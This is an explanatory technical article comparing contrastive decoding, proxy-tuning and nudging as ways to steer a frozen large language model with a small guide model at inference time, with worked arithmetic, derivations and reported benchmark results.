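# Steering a large language model with a small guide model at inference time: contrastive decoding, proxy-tuning and nudging compared

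## How a frozen language model can be steered while it writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers usually change its behavior by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Other methods leave the weights unchanged, or "frozen", and steer the model at inference time, while it produces text. Some of them use a much smaller language model, called the guide model, to influence which word the large one, called the target model, produces next. Three such methods are contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weak model's scores for possible next words from a strong model's; proxy-tuning, which adds to a large model's scores the difference that training made to a small model's; and nudging, which inserts single words from the small model where the large one gives no word a high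 probability.

### From a prefix to the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. In other languages, tokens tend to be smaller. For example, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Given the text so far, known as the prefix, the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and it means little alone; what matters is how far it stands above or below the others. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities:

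$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

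A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", and its text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A temperature setting divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and higher ones spread the probability more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to .59. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the network runs again on the longer text, repeating until it produces a special token that marks the end.

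Steering relies on two features of this loop. First, softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding a number to one of them multiplies that token's odds against every other token. If a guide adds 1 to the score of "the", its odds against "all" grow by a factor of about 2.7, its probability rises from .33 to .57, and greedy decoding switches to "the". If the guide adds only 0.2, "all" still has the highest score and the greedy output does not change. Second, each chosen token becomes part of the prefix, so one changed word can redirect everything after it, even if the guide never acts again.

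Greedy decoding is common in the experiments. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used it for the instruction-following tests in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, which introduced proxy-tuning, and Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used it throughout *NUDGING*.

### Base models and aligned models

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Told to translate "The small dog" into French, it finished the English sentence instead.

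Developers fix this with further stages of training, together called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Preference training uses pairs of responses to make the better one more probable. Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Researchers in this field call a model "aligned" if it has learned in this way to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

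The usual argument for steering a large base model with a small aligned model that knows less is that post-training changes mainly the form of the answers, while knowledge and ability come from pretraining. Fei and colleagues build on an earlier analysis of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, which found that post-training greatly changed the predictions at only a small set of mostly stylistic tokens. If that holds generally, a small model that has been through the same kind of training can supply the little that the large model lacks.

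The argument is probably too simple for newer models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that reinforcement learning improved the scores of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Compared with the preceding training stage, scores rose by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. A gain in reasoning is harder to explain as a change in style, and a small guide model may not be able to transfer it to a larger one.

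### Why leave the weights alone

Researchers most often give cost as the reason for steering a model instead of training it further. Fei and colleagues cite Tulu 3 405B, for which one stage of preference training took 11,776 hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Morrison and colleagues give figures for Olmo 3 at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights), each in a version that answers directly and a version that reasons at length first.

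| GPU-hours for the final post-training run | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct (answers directly) | 4,169 | 7,128 |
| Olmo 3 Think (reasons first) | 10,046 | 96,561 |

Tuning the 7B model instead of the 32B one would save about 40% of the GPU-hours for the Instruct version and about 90% for the Think version, not counting a supervised training stage that both versions share. This suggests that the saving depends heavily on what the guide is for. Both savings are small compared with the 1.1 million GPU-hours used to train the shared 32B base.

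In every post-training stage of Olmo 3, however, more than 91% of the computing went into development (trial settings, failed runs and comparisons) rather than final runs. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the theory of post-training is immature, so developers have to find the right settings for each base model by experiment. A guide that takes little computing to train and works on many target models would reduce the number of these experiments. Where a suitable small aligned model is already available for download, as it was for Fei and colleagues, developers don't need to train a guide, though using one still adds computation each time the system runs.

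Post-training also has to be repeated for every new size and generation of base model, because it only changes the weights of the model being trained.

Finally, the weights may be unavailable. Unlike open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, closed models are available to outsiders only through an app or a programming interface. Liu and colleagues present proxy-tuning as a way to customise a closed model, because the method needs only the model's output scores, but this depends on what the provider discloses. When they tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they could see only the five highest log probabilities at each step, so the test was very restricted.

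Apart from that case, the main experiments use open-weight models, and the largest target model in both Liu's and Fei's work is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to today's largest models, which have trillions of parameters.

### Mixing scores and handing over

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) classes both score-combining methods and nudging as methods that act during decoding, though the two work quite differently.

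Contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning are forms of always-on guidance because they do arithmetic on scores at every token. Each model processes the same prefix and returns its full list of logits. A program combines the lists entry by entry, applies softmax to the result and picks a token. The small model influences words like "of" as much as the words that decide whether the answer is a refusal. The result can also be a token that no model would have chosen alone. For example, if the target gives three tokens scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the guide adds 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3, 4 and 3. The second token has the highest total, although it ranked second in both lists.

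In a hand-over, by contrast, the target model writes alone most of the time. At each step, the program applies a confidence gate, a rule that tests how certain the target is. The measure of certainty is often the probability of the top token. With a threshold of 0.5, the target would count as unsure in the "So long and thanks for" example, because its top token, "all", has a probability of only 0.44. When the target is unsure, the guide chooses the next token or word without blending scores. The program adds this choice to the prefix, and the target continues. The intervention rate is the share of output tokens at which the guide acts.

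Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, describe both designs with one scheme, in which every method has a gate and always-on guidance is the special case where the gate is always open. The scheme also separates when the guide acts from what happens when it does. In nudging, the guide supplies the word itself, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' definition an open gate mixes the two models' predictions.

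Whether to steer only some tokens depends on how useful the guide is at an average token. Steering at every token may still change little at many of them, because there is almost nothing to add where training has barely changed the small model's scores. But a guide may also alter the output at positions where it cannot predict what should come next. Zhu and colleagues tested a tiny guide of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects the target's proposed tokens, and found that its decisions were close to chance at most positions. This is strong evidence against relying on that guide at every token, but weaker evidence about a guide with a thousand times as many parameters. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different approach, reporting the best balance of quality and efficiency when they steered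 between 20% and 80% of tokens.

### When two models split text differently

Adding logits entry by entry works only if each entry stands for the same token in both lists. In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, token number 509 is "ld". In a model with a different tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, number 509 may be an unrelated token, and the list may be longer or shorter. Liu and colleagues therefore require the guide and the target to share a vocabulary, though they need not come from the same model family. This rules out many pairs, because many open models have their own vocabularies, as Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues point out in *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025).

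Matching up the two models' token numbers would not be enough, because the models split text in different places. One model may treat " world" as a single token where another has " wor" followed by "ld". After "Hello", the first model's score for " world" then has no counterpart in the second model's list, and the second model's score for " wor" covers any word with that beginning. Converting the scores to probabilities does not help either. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that token-level probabilities from two models are not directly comparable when the models may split the same string differently.

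A language model also can't be relied on to finish a word when the prompt stops partway through it. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with OLMo 2 1B in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. After "Hello", the model gave " world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gave "ld" about 0.05%, although the longer prefix makes the intended word far more obvious. In its training text, " world" was always one token, so the model had never seen "ld" follow " wor".

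Hayase and colleagues combine models with different vocabularies by converting their token predictions into predictions of the next byte, the unit in which computers store text (one byte for an English letter, usually three for a Chinese character). Their program finds all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Any two models then make predictions over the same small set of bytes, so those predictions can be added and subtracted. They used this method to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of OLMo 2 models of 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 55.3% for the target alone to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small aligned model alone. However, generation is slower because the text is produced one byte at a time.

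A hand-over mostly avoids the difficulty because the models exchange text rather than scores, and each model can split that text into its own tokens. Fei and colleagues still found it better to pass whole words, split at spaces (for example, "Sure," with its comma), so that the target does not have to resume in the middle of a token.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment broadly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Jurafsky and Martin call the concept very underspecified because it leaves open whose needs and values count and what should happen when they conflict.

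Research on guide models mostly uses the word "alignment" in a much narrower sense. Fei and colleagues explain in a footnote that they primarily mean that a model follows instructions, not that it conforms to human values. The tests match this narrower sense. Liu and colleagues measured arithmetic, the quality of responses to open-ended instructions, truthfulness on misleading questions, and how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with toxic text. Most datasets in the nudging paper cover mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and one collection includes safety-critical prompts. Zhu and colleagues used automatic judges to score helpfulness and harmlessness.

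A good result on such tests shows that the combined system answers or declines requests as its developers intended. It is not evidence about values in the broad sense, least of all the target model's, because that model's weights are unchanged. The target model returns to its original behaviour when the guide is switched off.

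## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weak model's preferences

Contrastive decoding is the oldest of the three methods, and it uses the small model only as an example of what to avoid. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to get better prose out of a base model. The subtraction favours words that are much more likely under the large model than under the small one. Li and colleagues call the large target model the expert and the small guide model the amateur. Neither model was instruction-tuned in their experiments, so the subtraction can sharpen what the large model already does but can't align it, since it carries no information about how to answer a request or when to refuse one.

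### Why likely text is often bad text

When Li and colleagues used greedy decoding with GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, 71% of the 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words) in its output were repeats. The rate was still 40% for the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. Sampling avoids this repetition, but one unsuitable word drawn at random can take the text off topic. In one sample, GPT-2 XL began with a Sonic the Hedgehog video game and drifted into an email about a singer.

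Small models make the same mistakes as large ones, but more often. When both favour a repeated word, the large model usually gives it less probability and leaves some for better continuations. In one example, the large model gives high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which have already appeared in the text, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". Greedy decoding repeats the place names. After the subtraction, "1961" scores highest, because the small model gives even more probability to the repetitions and much less to the year.

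### The score and the plausibility constraint

The score of a candidate token $x$, given the text so far, is

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

This score is the logarithm of a ratio, so it can rank a very unlikely token highest. A token that is four times as likely under the expert as under the amateur scores 1.39, whether the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1 or 0.0004 and 0.0001. In the Hawaii example, the expert gives the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the amateur gives it about 8 in 100 trillion, nearly 40,000 times less. "NetMessage" therefore scores 10.6, the highest of any token and far above "1961".

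The score can also be too low for a token that is obviously right. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference between their log-probabilities is almost zero, and many bad continuations score higher.

Li and colleagues fix both problems with a plausibility constraint. A token stays in the running only if

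$$p_{\text{expert}}(x) \ge \alpha \cdot \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a token passes only if it has at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's most likely token. "1961" passes, but "NetMessage" does not. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so it is chosen despite its low score. When the expert's most likely token has a probability above about 0.91, no other token can pass. The constraint therefore works much like a confidence gate. Both models run at every token, but the amateur has no influence when the expert's top probability is above that threshold.

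The method depends on this rule. When Li and colleagues removed it, the output's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Its diversity score rose to 1.0, the maximum, because incoherent text rarely repeats itself.

Contrastive decoding builds a passage with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once. At each step, the search extends each one with tokens that pass the constraint, adds each token's score to its text's total, and keeps the five texts with the highest totals. Turning the scores into probabilities and sampling from them worked less well, with a MAUVE score of 0.85.

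How well contrastive decoding works depends on the kind of weak model used as the amateur. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the expert's family and let it see only the last token of the prompt, so that the subtraction would favor words that depend on the rest of the prompt. Text quality generally improved as the size gap between the two models grew. But an amateur that predicted each word from only the previous two lowered MAUVE to 0.73, probably because its errors have little in common with the expert's.

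### The original tests on news, Wikipedia and stories

Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL with the smallest GPT-2. They also paired the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with the 125-million-parameter version. The models received the first 32 words of a news article, a Wikipedia article or a story and continued it for 256 tokens. The main comparison was with nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. The results for stories show the general pattern. Diversity falls as repetition increases, and coherence measures how similar in meaning the continuation is to the prompt.

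| Story continuations | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| OPT-13B, greedy decoding | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| OPT-13B, nucleus sampling | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| OPT-13B, contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Contrastive decoding removed most of the repetition that greedy decoding produced and stayed closer to the subject than sampling did. It had the best MAUVE and coherence scores in all three domains.

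Paid raters also compared pairs of continuations and, on average, judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. For GPT-2 XL's stories, however, more raters preferred nucleus sampling for fluency (49% against 40%). In every domain, the share of raters who found contrastive decoding more coherent was smaller for OPT-13B than for GPT-2 XL, which suggests that a better base model gains less from the method.

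In summarisation, however, contrastive decoding with a small summarisation model as the amateur produced summaries that scored lower than those from ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues argue that, on such tasks, even the small model's most likely outputs are good, so subtracting its preferences removes good text.

### Human raters and the automatic metric disagree

A month later, *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the method with contrastive search, which has a similar name but needs only one model. Contrastive search takes the model's few most likely next tokens and penalises any whose internal representation closely resembles that of a token already in the text. Su had helped develop contrastive search, so the comparison was not neutral.

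Contrastive decoding and contrastive search both used GPT-2 XL and the prompts from Li and colleagues. For 150 prompts, four native English speakers chose which of two texts was more likely to have been written by a human. In every domain, contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score, but the raters preferred contrastive search.

| Domain | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Raters preferring contrastive decoding | Raters preferring contrastive search |
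|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. One reason may be that MAUVE compares whole collections of texts, while a rater reads one text at a time and notices its faults. In one of their news examples, the text generated by contrastive decoding begins one sentence after another with "The drones would".

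They propose judging text by diversity and coherence together, and measure coherence as the average log probability that another language model gives the text. This measure is also flawed, because it rates repetitive greedy output as the most coherent. The human preferences are better evidence than either metric. These preferences don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that people prefer contrastive decoding to sampling, but they weaken the case that contrastive decoding was the best method available even in 2022.

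### From better prose to better reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to problems with right answers. Lewis was also one of the original inventors. They kept the plausibility constraint but changed the score so that the expert's own preference still counts:

$$\text{score}(x) = (1+\beta)\, s_{\text{expert}}(x) - \beta\, s_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

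Here $s$ is a logit and $\beta$ sets the strength of the subtraction. At $\beta = 0$ the ranking depends only on the expert's logits, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the ranking under the original score. Suppose the expert's logits for two tokens are 3.0 and 2.8, and the amateur's are 3.0 and 1.0. Greedy decoding from the expert alone picks the first token. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores become 3.0 and 3.7, so greedy decoding picks the second.

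The expert was LLaMA 65B, an untuned model from Meta, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same design and training data. For tasks that required generated answers, the prompt usually included eight examples with step-by-step reasoning. For multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag, the score ranked the answer options.

| LLaMA 65B, $\beta$ = 0.5 | What the test covers | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
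|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Hard school science questions | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| StrategyQA | Multi-step yes/no questions | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Bare sums | Multiplication and subtraction | 58.4 | 57.6 |
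| OpenBookQA | Recall of science facts | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of general facts | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The gains were largest on problems that needed a chain of reasoning the large model could often manage and the small one could not. On GSM8K, the subtraction gave no consistent benefit without worked reasoning in the prompt. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the subtraction amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it cannot help with problems far beyond the expert's ability, including many in MATH. They also found that it reduced copying from the question.

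The losses on factual recall were small, but they fit the same explanation. A small model also knows many common facts, so subtracting its scores can penalise a correct answer that both models know. Smaller experts also scored lower on everyday knowledge, with the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA falling from 66.4 to 62.8 on CommonsenseQA.

The results depended heavily on $\beta$ and the choice of amateur. At $\beta = 1$, LLaMA 65B scored 44.6 on GSM8K, well below greedy decoding. With a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur, it scored 49.9, slightly below greedy decoding. The same 7B model taken from a tenth of the way through its training worked well as an amateur, giving a score of 57.0. This suggests that an amateur's usefulness depends on how much it has learned rather than on its size as such.

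O'Brien and Lewis left open whether large instruction-tuned models would benefit from contrastive decoding. Their one test of instruction-tuned models used Google's FLAN-T5 family, whose 11-billion-parameter version rose only from 16.4 to 17.4 on GSM8K.

### Contrastive decoding on newer models

There is little evidence that the original pairing of a large model with a small one improves recent instruction-tuned models. The broader technique of subtracting a worse prediction from a better one is still widely used, including as a baseline in safety tests. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines contrastive decoding as a weighted difference between any two sets of logits, which may come from two models, two prompts or two layers of one network. Some research on the original form still uses old models. For example, *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025), which uses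 several amateurs at once, tests GPT-2 XL and OPT.

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 decoding methods on the base and aligned chat versions of Llama 2 7B. On GSM8K, contrastive decoding raised the base model's accuracy from 13.9% with greedy decoding to 17.2%. The chat model gained less, rising from 24.8% to 26.5%. Beam search did as well as contrastive decoding on the base model and better on the chat model, at 28.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, contrastive decoding had the highest win rate of any method, 81.2% against 76.4% for greedy decoding. These figures are optimistic for every method, because Shi and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each dataset.

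They also suggest why such methods help aligned models less. The chat model was far more certain of its next token. Its entropy on GSM8K, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was 0.27, compared with 1.05 for the base model. The chat model also repeated itself much less, and contrastive decoding was designed to fix repetition.

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) found no overall benefit from contrastive decoding on a later model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model answered questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and a judge model marked whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. With contrastive decoding, 93% of answers were truthful, compared with 66% for greedy decoding, but fewer were informative, and the share that were both fell from 59% to 57%. Raising the strength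 of the subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the informative share from 76% to 42%, with no clear trend in truthfulness. Sun interprets these results as a sign of caution rather than better factual accuracy, since noncommittal answers are rarely false.

The evidence is thin, because the main comparison used only 100 questions, so the two-point drop is a difference of two answers. The strength test mostly used 50 questions per setting. Sun also does not name the amateur model, and O'Brien and Lewis's results depended heavily on the choice of amateur. Still, asking the same model to reason step by step gained 12 points on 200 questions, so contrastive decoding looks like a poor first choice for this purpose.

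Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, compared the probabilities that the expert and the amateur gave to the token contrastive decoding preferred. Their model pairs included Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 1B, both instruction-tuned, and Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 1.7B. The two probabilities differed by a factor of less than 2.7 at 81% of positions, and by less than 1.3 at 64%. With $\beta = 0.5$, a factor of 1.3 changes a token's weight by only about 13%, so at most positions the amateur probably makes little difference to the output.

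That work takes time. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that a 1.5B amateur added about 3% to the computation of a 65B expert. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that an 8B Llama ran about 1.3 times as fast alone as with its 1B amateur, because a small model's steps still take a substantial fraction of the time of a large model's. To recover the lost speed, they use a very small third network to propose several tokens ahead, which the expert and amateur then check together. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times faster for the 8B models and about twice as fast for a 70B Llama, without changing the distribution of its output. The same method also speeds up the expert on its own, so the subtraction still adds time.

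### Whether the subtraction causes the gains

Research on models that take images as well as text has raised a more basic doubt about whether the contrast helps at all. Developers use contrastive decoding in these models to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the picture. They get the weaker prediction by altering the input to provoke such errors. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the gains on a standard test were unrelated to any reduction in hallucinations. The improvements came partly from a crude shift of the answers in one direction and partly from the plausibility constraint, which removed so many candidates that sampling became greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) likewise attributed the gain in free-form descriptions entirely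 to the constraint, not the contrast.

This explanation cannot account for O'Brien and Lewis's results, because they compared against greedy decoding. The constraint never removes the expert's top token, so applying it alone would not have changed the greedy output. The explanation does cast doubt on any experiment whose only baseline is sampling.

Some variants do report gains on newer models, though they change where the contrast comes from or when it applies. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts only at tokens where the model is unsure and uses no small model. The weaker prediction comes from the same model reading a version of the text in which placeholders replace the words it was most confident about. Accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics rose by about 3 to 5% for Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The baseline was sampling, so the same doubt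 applies to this gain. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports smaller but consistent gains when Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, including chat versions, classify text using examples in the prompt.

Subtraction can also remove behaviour that the developers wanted. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) examines questions about images where the instructions allow the model to abstain. That instruction also affects the weaker prediction, so subtracting it cancels part of the tendency to abstain, and some correct abstentions become wrong answers. The same could plausibly happen to refusals if both the expert and the amateur had safety training.

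The result of the subtraction depends on how the two models differ. If the amateur is the expert before post-training, the difference between them is what post-training added. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses this pairing to generate examples for training other models to follow instructions. Proxy-tuning computes the same kind of difference with a small model and applies it to a large one.

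## Proxy-tuning: adding a small model's training difference to a large model

Proxy-tuning needs two versions of a small model, one from before a stage of training and one from after it. Liu and colleagues published the method under that name in January 2024. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) had presented the same equation three months earlier under the name "emulated fine-tuning". Both groups mainly steered large untuned models with pairs of small models of about 7 billion parameters each. The largest model steered was Falcon 180B, in Mitchell's paper, while most work in this field goes no higher than 70 billion parameters.

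### The rule and two ways to read it

Proxy-tuning combines the logits $s$ of three models, the large untuned model $M$, the small tuned model $M^+$ and the small untuned model $M^-$:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left[s_M + s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}\right]$$

The difference $s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}$ is the logit offset. A token gains in the large model if training raised its score in the small one, and loses if training lowered it. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the rule can also be written as

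$$p \propto p_M \cdot \frac{p_{M^+}}{p_{M^-}}$$

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. An untuned model may give the year instead of the place, while a small tuned model gives a place but may get it wrong. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Year of birth | Correct city | Wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
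| Small untuned model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned model | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Combined | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Training made both cities 2.4 times as likely in the small model and the year one-fifteenth as likely. Applying these factors to the large model's probabilities removes the year as a likely answer and keeps the correct city more likely than the other. Neither the large untuned model nor the small tuned model would reliably have given the correct city on its own.

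The same sum can also be written as $s_{M^+} + (s_M - s_{M^-})$. This starts with the small tuned model and adds the difference between a large and a small untuned model, as in contrastive decoding. On this reading, the small tuned model already behaves as it should, and the large one adds what it learned from pretraining at greater scale.

If proxy-tuning is a substitute for training the large model, the natural benchmark is a large model that has had that training. If it is a way to improve the small tuned model, the steered system has to outperform that small model alone, since otherwise there is no reason to run the large one.

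Contrastive decoding needs its plausibility constraint to keep out absurd tokens. Mitchell and colleagues expected a milder form of this problem and tried ignoring the large-to-small ratio for tokens to which the small tuned model assigned low probability. This made little difference, probably because the small tuned model's own probability stays in the product, so a token with a probability near zero needs an enormous ratio to be chosen. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at the loosest setting and rose to about 0.35 at stricter ones.

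An optional strength parameter $\alpha$ multiplies the offset:

$$s_M + \alpha\,(s_{M^+} - s_{M^-})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the large model unsteered, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the standard rule, which Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments.

### Origins in making text less toxic

The equation with $\alpha$ comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, who used it to control toxicity and sentiment. Their small models differed from those in proxy-tuning because both had extra training. One learned from about 1.4 million online comments that no rater had marked as toxic, and the other from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had. They called the first the "expert" and the second the "anti-expert". (In contrastive decoding, by contrast, the expert is the large model.)

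GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of a set of harmless prompts. Adding the difference between the two smallest guides, at a strength of 2, cut this to 12%. The largest version of the non-toxic model, trained on clean text, still had a rate of 46% when used alone, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the guides. The steered text was somewhat less predictable to a larger language model, usually a sign of lower fluency, but human raters found the output with the largest guides as fluent as GPT-2's own.

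Liu, Sap and colleagues also tried subtracting the toxic model alone, with the target as its own expert. The resulting score has the same form as the one O'Brien and Lewis later used for contrastive decoding. This method reduced the rate to 19%, but fluency and diversity worsened more.

*DExperts* kept only the target model's most likely tokens, those that together held 90% of the probability, before adding the offset. Proxy-tuning drops this safeguard, so it can promote a token that the target would almost never have chosen, which allows larger changes in behaviour.

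### The offset as an implicit reward

The case for proxy-tuning so far rests on the intuition that if training improved the small model, the same change should help the large one. Mitchell and colleagues give a more formal justification based on reinforcement learning.

Developers often train a model to earn a high reward, a score for how good a response is, while penalising it for drifting too far from where it started. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, the goal is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

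$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, meaning the model before training. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

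This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one average gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, turns it into a probability distribution. The expression then becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible $\pi$ is the distribution itself:

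$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideal training reweights the old model's responses by a factor that grows exponentially with their reward. A response with zero probability under the old model still has zero probability after training.

The next step is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

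The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response ranks highest. We can therefore use $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned and untuned models' probabilities for a response as its reward. If training made one response four times as likely and left another's probability unchanged, the first has a reward higher by $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$.

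Finally, Mitchell and colleagues take this implicit reward from the small pair and apply the reweighting formula to the large untuned model:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y|x) \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y|x)}$$

This is the proxy-tuning rule for a whole response. Ideal training of the large model would produce the same result if it used the reward implied by the pair of small models and the same penalty for drift.

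The argument applies to any tuned model, even one trained without reinforcement learning, because some reward function always fits the change. But this implicit reward describes whatever training did to the small model, including mistakes, and it isn't guaranteed to be a good reward for a model that can write different and better responses.

Developers can therefore mix rewards after training. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B Llama 2 model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their offsets in varying proportions. Changing the proportions moved the output smoothly between the two goals, and replacing the 7B target with a 70B model improved the trade-off.

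### Where the token-by-token version is only approximate

The derivation applies to complete responses, and its normaliser $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. Proxy-tuning instead applies the ratio one token at a time and normalises over the vocabulary at each step. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as an approximation.

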